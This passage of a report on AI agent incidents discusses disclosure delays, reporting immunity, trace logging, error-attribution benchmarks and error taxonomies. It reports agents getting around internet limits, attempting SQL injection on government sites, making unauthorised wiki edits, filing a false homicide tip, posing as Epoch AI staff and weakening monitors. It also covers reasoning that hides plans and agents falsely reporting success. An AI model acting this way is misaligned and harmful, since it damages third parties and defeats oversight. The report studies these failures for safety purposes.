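The research organisation Transluce found other cases in public records. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of a security service that visits web addresses for its users. They found signs that AI agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access since at least 6 March 2026, two months before the earliest previously known activity. They linked some of the traffic to groups of agents already attributed to OpenAI. They rated their confidence lower where the evidence was weaker.

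The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites for similar activity and found that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits to some of its wikis (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Wikimedia had waited to be notified, nobody would have known how far the activity had spread.

OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health scheme, about an agent that had reached non-public files on a statistics portal. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* dates the event to 18 June and the notification to 10 September, 84 days later. Australian officials said the portal held no individual medical information. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar.

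In another case, agents looking for school statistics made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. They then attempted an SQL injection, which hides database commands in an ordinary-looking request. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that the department received notice on 25 September, 100 days later. The department found no damage, and nobody has confirmed whose agents they were.

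Delays this long can destroy evidence. TechRadar points out that organisations often keep activity logs for only 90 days, so a department that hears of an attack on day 100 may have no records left to check.

Security specialists quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) were surprised that the laboratories lacked internal controls to notice such behaviour as it happened. Faster detection is possible. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found 19 actions outside the permitted limits in 10 of the 122 runs of one cybersecurity test. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that the institute detected them on the 28th. The activity therefore went undetected for up to three days, rather than for months.

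### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The false homicide tip took 81 days to reach the people it concerned. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, submitted it on the night of 18 July 2026 through a police website for information about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

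Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the automated test and added a check for future tests. The company told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. Anthropic and the police both made the case public on 9 October.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. New York's 72-hour limit could have shortened only those nine days, and only if the tip had met the law's definition of an incident. California's 15-day limit would not have shortened the delay. A strict reporting deadline can therefore do little about a company that rarely checks what its agents have done, and could discourage it from checking. A duty to review traces within a set time would address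 the 72 days before discovery.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing of the tip until Anthropic called, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam marking had kept it from investigators and left nobody with a reason to ask where it came from, so the public would probably never have learned of it without Anthropic's own search. The company deserves some credit for looking, but it took far too long to do so.

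### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that Trajectory's agents had attacked, both published accounts of what went wrong. Trajectory had asked about 40 agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and had repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents looked for the answers on the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test in question.

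Epoch AI noticed the traffic on 20 October. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* describes how Epoch AI staff opened a "hotline" for the agents to write to them and put up a decoy for the agents to query. Within three hours, the decoy had received 36,411 requests and the staff 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently verified this.

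According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory Labs found the activity when it reread the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue the tests on a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were using a copy and returned to the real site. Epoch AI agreed to further tests from 26 October, this time knowing that the agents would have internet access. Trajectory Labs suspended all its testing on 2 November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents reached no private data.

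Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published their reports on the same day, within five weeks of the first probe. Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that no regulator had required either to publish. Trajectory Labs described its failings in detail, including a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed three standards for companies that test AI systems: obtain informed consent beforehand, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

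Neely thinks that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. He compares the reports to the private inspections of ships and electrical goods that insurers funded long before governments passed safety laws. The comparison may be too optimistic. He admits that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. Epoch AI was also an unusual victim because it could recognise AI agents and had an audience for its findings. A small company with an unattended website has neither advantage, so an agent's developer could expect it not to report an incident.

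### Whether AI companies should receive immunity

The argument for immunity starts from the fact that only developers can see many incidents. An outside researcher may find traces of an agent's requests on a public server, but can't find an escape attempt that a safeguard stopped inside the laboratory. Disclosure can hurt the developer, though. After Anthropic informed the Super Intelligence Force of the cases it had found, the White House referred to the "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government systems. A non-profit safety group is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit. A company that sees this may search its transcripts less thoroughly or have lawyers rewrite what it finds.

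Flores objects that lawmakers and voters would struggle to accept such an offer to AI companies after a summer of escaped agents. He adds that controllers and radar operators can spot aviation violations without anyone reporting them. A pilot who strays into closed airspace may expect the FAA to find out, so the immunity is worth having, whereas an AI developer can often expect that nobody will notice. Accascina concedes that this is a very good point, but replies that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record where none exists. That is true, but a common system gives a reluctant company no reason to contribute.

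Waiving penalties for those who report also affects companies differently from individuals. A pilot who admits to mishearing the radio risks their career over a momentary mistake. An AI developer decides over months how closely to monitor its agents and how much to spend on containing them, and it makes money from moving quickly. If it could cancel every penalty by filing a report, it would have less reason to spend more on containment.

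Aviation already treats companies differently from pilots. The FAA runs a separate disclosure programme for airlines and other businesses it regulates, with tougher terms than NASA's. NASA would keep a pilot's name from the FAA, but a company using the FAA's programme must identify itself. It must report an inadvertent violation promptly, before the FAA learns of it, and stop the violation at once. It must then make a lasting fix that the FAA accepts and let the FAA check the work. If it does all this, the FAA closes the case without a fine.

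An AI regulator could offer similar terms. A developer would escape a penalty from the regulator if it found an unauthorised action by its agents, reported it before anyone else did and fixed the cause, but the organisations harmed could still sue. Transluce's work gives developers some reason to accept such an offer, because an outsider might now find and report the action first. The immunity should not cover a company that ignored an earlier warning about the same weakness. Reporting the most serious events should be compulsory and carry no immunity, much as NASA's promise does not cover accidents.

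The American government may be moving towards some form of immunity. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent sells software and is not a news organisation, so its claim needs government confirmation. Limiting federal liability would not bind state regulators or stop private lawsuits. Its value would also depend on whether companies had to fix the fault to qualify.

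Employees of AI companies also need protection. NASA accepts reports from individuals, so a mechanic can describe a dangerous practice without asking the airline. AI reporting channels mostly rely on companies to report on themselves. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But an engineer who sees an agent bypass a minor restriction has no outside body like NASA to tell. Protecting that engineer would be easier to defend than protecting the employer, because it would not excuse the company from anything.

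## Recording what an agent did and finding the step that went wrong

After somebody reports an incident, an investigator has to work out what happened and where it started to go wrong. Air accident investigators can usually begin with the aircraft's flight recorders. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is its trace, but developers have no common standard for what a trace must contain or how long to keep it.

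### What flight recorders capture

Most airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine power and the positions of the controls. American rules require 88 kinds of measurement on airliners built since August 2002, and the recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and background sounds such as alarms and switch clicks. Each recorder's memory is in a casing that must survive a violent impact and an hour in a fire at 1,100 degrees Celsius.

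Investigators trust these records partly because of the casing, but also because the data recorder works automatically and pilots can't choose what it stores or edit it afterwards. It logs both the movement of a control and the movement of the wing or tail surface it operates, which helps investigators tell a pilot's mistake from a mechanical fault. They can also check the two recordings against each other and against radar data collected outside the aircraft.

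Flight recorders sometimes fail. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but the voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the event. In 1997, both recorders on a SilkAir Boeing 737 stopped working before the aircraft dived into a river in Indonesia, killing all 104 people on board. American investigators thought somebody in the cockpit had probably disconnected them, while the Indonesian investigators could not determine the cause of the crash. An agent's records can also expire before anyone looks at them, and the agent under investigation may be able to interfere with them.

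### The records an agent investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues adapted the layered approach of aviation investigators to agents. Their framework sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors come from the way developers built the agent. They include its training data and training methods, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.
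- Contextual factors belong to the particular task. Examples are a vague request, a faulty tool, more access than the job requires, or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task. It may overlook information, misinterpret it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly.

The word "cognitive" here describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code, or misunderstand subscriptions and bill customers only once. It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available, or leave out error handling.

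One incident can involve all three groups. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. The scaffolding failed to filter the email (a system factor), and an attacker could place the email in an inbox that Copilot read (a contextual factor). The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Each error would need a different fix, and Microsoft's public notices do not include the logs or reasoning text that could show which one occurred.

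The framework therefore links each kind of record to the causes it can help to test:

| Record | Causes it helps to test |
|---|---|
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | System factors |
| Training documentation and a log of changes to each model version | System factors |
| The user's prompt, and web pages or other material the agent read | Contextual factors |
| Each tool's version, permissions, errors and state before and after use | Contextual factors |
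| Reasoning text, replies, tool calls and timestamps | All three groups |
| Exact model version and settings, and access to the same model | All three groups, mainly by reconstructing the incident |

Permissions deserve particular care because they often determine how much damage a mistake can do. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to record how the agent got access to each tool, which a record of a successful login alone would not show. For example, the user may have supplied a password, or the agent may have created its own account.

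A log of changes matters because some failures begin long before the run. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. An investigator with only the conversations could have described the flattery but would have had little chance of explaining it.

Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report include the model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete log for a default period in case an investigator asks for it, and for longer if the agent was making purchases or handling other risky tasks. They note that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange for no storage at all. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to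 the Philadelphia police, so if a similar incident took as long to discover, a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted.

Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports a longer baseline for American federal agencies, under which logs remain searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. CISA also warns that collected logs can still be useless in an investigation if the data arrives late, lacks details, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as a summary. An agent's full traces can be enormous, so developers may be especially tempted to keep only a model's summary of each run. They would then lack the evidence needed to check that summary.

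But complete traces create a privacy problem. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, the workshop's report describes a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Aviation faced a similar problem with cockpit conversations. American law generally bars accident investigators from releasing the audio to the public but lets them publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Developers could likewise keep the full trace under restricted access and publish only the steps that explain the incident.

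Insurers could give developers a reason to keep good records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim involving an AI agent. A company that had deleted its agent's traces might then struggle to get its claim paid.

### Where a trace can mislead

Unlike a cockpit recording of what pilots said to each other, an agent's reasoning text is generated by the model, and it may never mention something that the model's next action depends on. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, who gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the answer. In a similar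 test in 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

An agent's reasoning text is better at supporting a suspicion than at ruling one out. If the agent writes down a plan to cheat and then carries it out, the investigator has good evidence. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't cheat, because models can learn to hide their plans.

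An agent's account of its results needs checking too. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which surveyed people who build agents, describes agents that report success even when their code fails to compile. One respondent said that many failures are "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". These errors produce no warning message, so later steps can build on them.

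ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop wanted investigators to have more reasoning text and recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of activity inside the AI system that ordinary security tools may not capture. Those tools monitor networks, computers and logins, and can miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. The recommendation is sensible, provided that investigators compare the reasoning text with the tool calls and don't assume it is a truthful account of what the agent did.

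Another weakness is that investigators may be unable to reproduce a run. Engineers investigating a mechanical failure can often put an identical part under the same load. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can respond differently to the same prompt. A website the agent visited may also have changed since the run. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST report identifies variation in AI outputs under similar conditions as an obstacle to forensic work.

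Good records make a failed run easier to reproduce. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) and the setting that controls how random those choices are. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October 2026 guidance from the three agencies goes further by asking organisations to preserve the model's weights and the environment it ran in, as far as an investigation needs them. An investigator can then repeat the run many times, feeding the agent the recorded tool results instead of the live web. If the error appears in 30 of 100 repeats, a single rerun without the error proves very little, but the investigator can test a repair against the 30 failures.

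An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to alter the logs stored there. TechRadar notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. It recommends keeping records out of the agent's reach and treating the agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence. The most useful independent record is often the log of the system the agent acted on, such as the police website in the Philadelphia case. A company that uses another firm's agent may have no access to the agent's trace, but it still has the logs of its own login system, cloud services and databases.

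Participants in the NIST workshop called for better preservation of evidence and for detailed records of deployed agents and the software around them. According to The Vanguard USA, the October guidance advises organisations to have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, and to confirm that logging works before restarting them. CISA warns that an attacker who compromises a logging system can corrupt the evidence. Its guidance treats the output of AI tools that analyse logs as derived data, so if a model summarises a trace, the original trace remains the authoritative record.

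### The decisive error

Even with a complete and accurate trace, an investigator still has to work out which mistake caused the failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) explains that an early error can spread through the following steps and become visible only later. The investigator has to separate that error from its consequences and from other mistakes that made no difference.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a formal test for finding the step that went wrong. A mistake is a decisive error if the run failed but would have succeeded with a correct action at that step. If several steps pass the test, the earliest one counts.

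Suppose a manager asks an agent to order 40 chairs for an office. The trace, invented for this example, goes as follows:

1. The agent searches a supplier's catalogue with a mistyped product code and gets an error.
2. It corrects the code, and the catalogue returns "£180, pack of 4".
3. It writes in its reasoning text that the chairs cost £180 each.
4. It multiplies £180 by 40 and gets £7,200.
5. It checks the budget of £10,000 and finds that the order fits.
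6. It orders 40 units, which are packs and not chairs.
7. The delivery tool rejects the booking because 160 chairs won't fit in one van.
8. The agent books four vans and tells the manager that the chairs are on their way.

The wrong quantity first becomes visible at step 7, when the booking is rejected. An investigator who started there might miss the error by blaming the delivery tool or the agent's decision to hire more vans. A bigger van would still have delivered 160 chairs. Correcting the order to ten packs at step 6 would have fixed the quantity, and so would correcting the calculation at step 4. The earliest correction that works is at step 3, where the agent mistook the price of a pack for the price of a chair. Correcting the typing error at step 1 would have changed nothing, because the agent fixed that error itself and would still have misread the price.

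Step 3 is a cognitive error, but the other two groups of causes suggest better repairs. The catalogue could return the price per chair and the number of chairs in separate fields (context), and the scaffolding could compare the number of chairs ordered with the number the manager requested (system). Either change would also help other agents that might misread a pack size.

Zhang and colleagues' formal definition has a loophole, because it allows the investigator to correct the later steps as well as the mistaken one. Taken literally, it would allow someone to correct the typing error at step 1, correct everything after it, and declare step 1 decisive because the run now succeeds. The remedy is to correct one step and then let the agent carry on as it otherwise would have. This is harder to apply, because the investigator must either predict what the agent would have done or rerun it from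 that point.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loophole by looking for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, which excludes step 1 and selects step 3. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed traces, also ignores errors that an agent corrects without affecting the outcome. It looks for the first unsuccessful subtask, which is less precise because a subtask can cover several steps.

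Some failures have no single decisive step. If the agent had also sent the chairs to the wrong address, the run would still have failed after correcting either mistake alone. In other cases the fault lies in the request. Barke and colleagues examined 39 failed runs by a customer service agent in a simulated shop, and in a third of them the critical failure was that the agent lacked information it needed from the customer. A catalogue should let investigators record several necessary corrections, or none, instead of making them choose one step.

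### Finding the error automatically

Finding the decisive error by hand is slow. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the 184 failures in Who&When, the collection of failed runs that accompanies Zhang and colleagues' definition. The experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first judgments and settled those by discussion. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed more than 20 minutes for a typical run. A company whose agents complete millions of tasks can't examine them all this way, so several groups have tested whether language models can find the error instead.

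#### Who&When

The failures in Who&When come from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different jobs work together. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, while Microsoft researchers designed one, Magentic-One, by hand. The systems tried to answer difficult questions that required tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Each failure has labels for the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason.

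Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the error. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it decided which half of the log contained the error, then divided that half again, until one step remained.

Reading the whole log worked best for naming the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. But this method found the decisive step less than 9% of the time, which is worse than the roughly 12% expected from guessing. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the decisive step, but was right only 14.2% of the time.

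Longer logs made the task harder, and every method's accuracy in naming the step that went wrong fell close to zero on the longest Magentic-One logs, which ran to as many as 130 steps. Two models designed for extended reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not consistently outperform GPT-4o. Combining two of the methods raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs to 12.3%, but used nearly nine times as much text as reading the whole log once.

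The results are more encouraging for an investigator who needs only a starting point. On the Magentic-One logs, the model that read the whole log at once located the error to within five steps 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified which agent made the most decisive errors overall, though they often got individual cases wrong. A catalogue's maintainers could therefore use such a tool to find which component fails most often, but not to explain a particular incident.

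#### TRAIL

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model must find every error in a trace, not only the decisive one, and name its type. The collection has 148 traces of agents that researched questions or fixed software bugs, with 841 errors marked by hand, nearly six per trace. The researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra restrictions, such as a limit on the length of its output, to produce more errors, so the mix of errors may not match ordinary use.

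The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the place and the type of error right 18.3% of the time on the research traces and 5% on the bug-fixing ones. It got the place right, regardless of type, 54.6% and 23.8% of the time. Length was again part of the difficulty. The average research trace contained about 287,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the longest had 7.5 million. Three of the eight models could not process the bug-fixing traces.

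Both studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. In TRAIL, giving OpenAI's o3 more time to reason improved its results slightly. But longer traces reduced accuracy in both studies, and agents now work on much longer tasks, so their traces may also be harder to analyse.

#### AgentErrorTaxonomy and AgentDebug

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn from Failures*, tried to repair failed runs as well as diagnose them. Their AgentErrorTaxonomy sorts errors by where they occur in the agent's work: memory, reflection on earlier steps, planning, action, and the surrounding system. They labelled failed runs from three tests of simulated household chores, online shopping and research questions. Their debugging method, AgentDebug, checks each step for errors, picks out the critical one, and lets the agent try again from there with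 advice on what went wrong.

AgentDebug found the critical step with 17% higher accuracy than the strongest rival method, and its advice raised the agents' task success by up to 26% in relative terms. An error is decisive if correcting it would make the run succeed, so a successful second attempt is useful evidence that AgentDebug found the right step. But the agent may have succeeded by luck or because the advice helped with something else. Investigators could check by also rerunning the agent from the same point without advice.

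#### AgentRx and other work from 2026

Barke and colleagues collected 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including the simulated shop, Magentic-One, and a Microsoft system that investigates faults in cloud services. Annotators first marked every failure in a run and then chose the critical one. The 44 runs from Magentic-One contained 295 failures, or nearly seven per run, which helps explain why models so often pick the wrong failure as the critical one.

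AgentRx, the diagnostic method they built, does not simply ask a model where a run went wrong. It works through these stages:

1. It converts the logs of different systems into one format.
2. It writes rules that the run ought to obey, using the descriptions of the tools, any company policy and what has happened in the run so far.
3. It checks each step against the relevant rules. Ordinary code checks the simple ones, such as whether two numbers match, and a language model checks those that need interpretation.
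4. It lists every violation with the evidence for it.
5. A language model reads the run and the list, then names the critical step and the type of failure. It may ignore a violation that the context excuses.

In one run, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 types of T-shirt were available. AgentRx wrote a rule that recounted the shirts in the tool's response and found the agent's number was wrong. A similar rule could have caught the chair order at step 3 by comparing the agent's price per chair with the catalogue's price and pack size. Misinterpreting a tool's output, as in these examples, was the critical failure in a fifth to a third of cases in the four groups of runs that Barke and colleagues compared.

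Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx located the critical step 75% more accurately on average than earlier methods, the largest improvement among the methods described here. This is a relative gain, as a rise from 20% accuracy to 35% would be, and not the share of cases in which AgentRx finds the right step. AgentRx also identified the type of failure 30% more accurately than the researchers' own simpler versions. Its list of violations may be as valuable as its accuracy, because a person can check the evidence for each one without reading the whole trace.

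A disagreement over the right answers complicates the comparison with Who&When. In one Magentic-One run, Who&When marks a failure that the team recovered from by handing the work to a different agent. Barke and colleagues place the critical failure later, when an agent invented a file location. A program that matched one collection's label for that run would score zero on it in the other. Some of the apparent inaccuracy in these tests may therefore come from people disagreeing about which step was decisive.

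All of these methods diagnose runs that have already failed. *ProbeAgent* (2026) also tests its diagnosis by designing and running new tasks that should cause the same failure. A diagnosis that correctly predicts new failures is more credible than one that only fits an old trace. For example, if an agent analyses some data but never exports the resulting file, ProbeAgent might test whether the agent also omits the export after a database query.

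For now, an automatic method is best used to suggest a few steps for a person to read. Whoever enters the incident in a catalogue should record the step judged to have gone wrong, the rule used to choose it, and whether a person or a model chose it. They should also keep the trace so that a later investigator with a better method can re-examine it.

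## Classifying errors so that different people reach the same answer

Once an investigator has found the step where a run went wrong, they have to classify the mistake. In the invented case of the office chairs, the agent mistook the price of a pack for the price of one chair. One person might file that as a misread tool result, another as a planning error and a third as a wrong order. If all three work on the same catalogue, its count of planning errors depends on who filed each error. An error taxonomy therefore needs rules for applying its categories, and somebody has to test whether people who follow the rules agree.

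### The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) complained in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* that most accident databases followed no theory of human error, which made it hard to use them to work out what to change. They built their scheme, HFACS, from more than 300 American naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from the army, air force and civilian agencies. Its four levels come from the psychologist James Reason's layered model of accidents, to which they added specific categories.

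| Level | Categories in the 2000 version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | A pilot leaves out an item on a checklist |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; poor teamwork; lack of personal readiness | A tired crew stop telling each other what they see |
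| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; badly planned operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations | A scheduler pairs a domineering captain with a timid co-pilot |
| Organisational influences | Management of resources; organisational climate; operational processes | Budget cuts reduce training |

The categories of unsafe act depend on what the pilot meant to do. In a skill-based error, attention or memory fails during something the pilot does almost automatically. In a decision error, the pilot carries out a plan as intended but the plan is wrong. A perceptual error follows from misjudging height or speed, for example. In a violation, the pilot deliberately disregards a rule.

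Shappell and Wiegmann also give rules for cases near a boundary. A perceptual error is the pilot's wrong response to a visual illusion, not the illusion itself. Drinking too soon before a flight breaks a rule, but the coder files it under personal readiness because it didn't happen in the cockpit. A coder who finds a routine violation, such as a habit of flying in marginal weather, must also look for the supervisor who tolerated it.

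In 1972, an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades while its crew were trying to fix what turned out to be a burnt-out indicator light. Somebody had accidentally disconnected the setting that held the aircraft's altitude, and nobody was watching the instruments. A coder using HFACS would record a failure of attention and, one level up, poor teamwork, since one crew member should have kept flying the aircraft. The teamwork code suggests training crews to divide the work in an emergency, which the attention code does not. HFACS is meant to direct investigators towards such remedies and to let a safety officer see whether the same weakness recurs across many accidents.

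The 2000 version has 17 categories. Later versions have 19 because they add the physical environment and the technological environment to the preconditions. The technological environment covers the design of controls, so before then the preconditions had no separate category for the identical levers in the wartime bombers.

### The Basel event types

The seven Basel event types and HFACS both include ordinary mistakes at work, but the Basel types are used to add up financial losses.

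| Event type | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader hides a position from the bank |
| External fraud | A thief forges cheques or hacks into accounts |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | An employee wins a discrimination claim |
| Clients, products and business practices | The bank sells customers an unsuitable product |
| Damage to physical assets | A flood destroys a branch |
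| Business disruption and system failures | The payment system stops working |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk sends money to the wrong account |

Each type has narrower categories and a list of typical cases, which help a clerk classify an unusual loss. Separate rules cover overlaps with other kinds of risk. For example, a loss already counted as credit risk stays out of the operational total, so that the bank doesn't hold capital against the same loss twice.

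The event types describe what happened, not why. A trader who adds a zero to an order by mistake has caused an execution loss, whether the reason was exhaustion, poor training or a confusing screen. The bank can compare its execution losses with those of other banks in the ORX pool, but it can't tell from the event type what to fix. With HFACS, investigators can see what might need fixing, but they have no way to add up a failure of attention and a shortage of training.

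### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two coders give the same label. This overstates how reliably they agree, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa.

Suppose two coders read the same 100 traces and label each one as either a planning error or a tool error. Both use the planning label 70 times and the tool label 30 times:

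| | Coder B: planning | Coder B: tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: planning | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Coder A: tool | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 20 = 80 traces, so observed agreement is 0.80. If each had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would both have chosen "planning" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the traces and "tool" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

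Kappa compares how far the coders beat chance with how far they could have beaten it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A common scale, which the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, calls 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Here, 80% agreement corresponds to only a moderate kappa. Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary.

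Kappa also can't show whether the coders are right. Two people who learned the same mistaken rule will agree perfectly.

### Do people agree when they use HFACS?

Safety specialists still dispute how consistently people apply HFACS, even after decades of use. In *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that most papers reported acceptable agreement. Agreement was higher when coders had more training and when users stayed close to the original scheme, which two of the three reviewers had designed.

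Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied in a letter that the review misrepresented three of its sources. By his count, five of the six studies that specifically tested agreement between coders had found HFACS unreliable. The three disputed studies used the US Department of Defense's version, which adds about 147 narrow "nanocodes" beneath the main categories. Overall agreement in these studies looked acceptable mainly because coders agreed on which nanocodes clearly did not apply.

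This effect can be large. If two coders each choose five of the 147 nanocodes for an accident and have none in common, they disagree about ten codes and agree that the other 137 don't apply. That gives 93% agreement, although they haven't agreed on any cause. Kappa for the same result is slightly below zero.

According to Burnham, the Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the defence version of HFACS was unreliable. Shappell answered that nanocodes are local additions and not part of HFACS, and that the Air Force should have used fewer of them instead of abandoning the framework.

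Shappell's side has better evidence for the broad categories. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) gave 125 safety professionals from two-day training workshops 95 causes from real industrial accidents, five for each of the 19 categories. The participants sorted the causes consistently with one another and with their own answers two weeks later. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts apply the scheme to observations from heart surgery, and measured kappas of 0.635 and 0.642.

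But Ergai and colleagues gave their coders causes that had already been identified. In his reply to Burnham, Shappell says other studies found less agreement partly because their coders had to identify the causes before classifying them. A real investigator has to do both. Anyone testing how well a scheme works in practice should therefore give coders whole cases and report agreement for each category as well as overall. Designers should add narrow categories only where coders have shown that they can tell them apart.

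### How MAST was built

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is the best-known set of error categories built from agents' traces. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts read 150 traces from multi-agent systems based on large language models. The experts started without a fixed list of errors, compared each new failure with earlier ones, and ended with 14 failure modes under three headings:

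| Heading | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against the agent's own stated reasoning |
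| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking the result incompletely or not at all; checking it wrongly |

Three of the annotators then tested the categories on 15 traces, five at a time. In the first round, their kappa was only 0.24. They discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions until they could settle every case, then labelled new traces separately. Kappa was 0.92 and 0.84 in the next two rounds, and Cemri and colleagues report the average, 0.88. On systems not used to build the taxonomy, kappa was 0.79.

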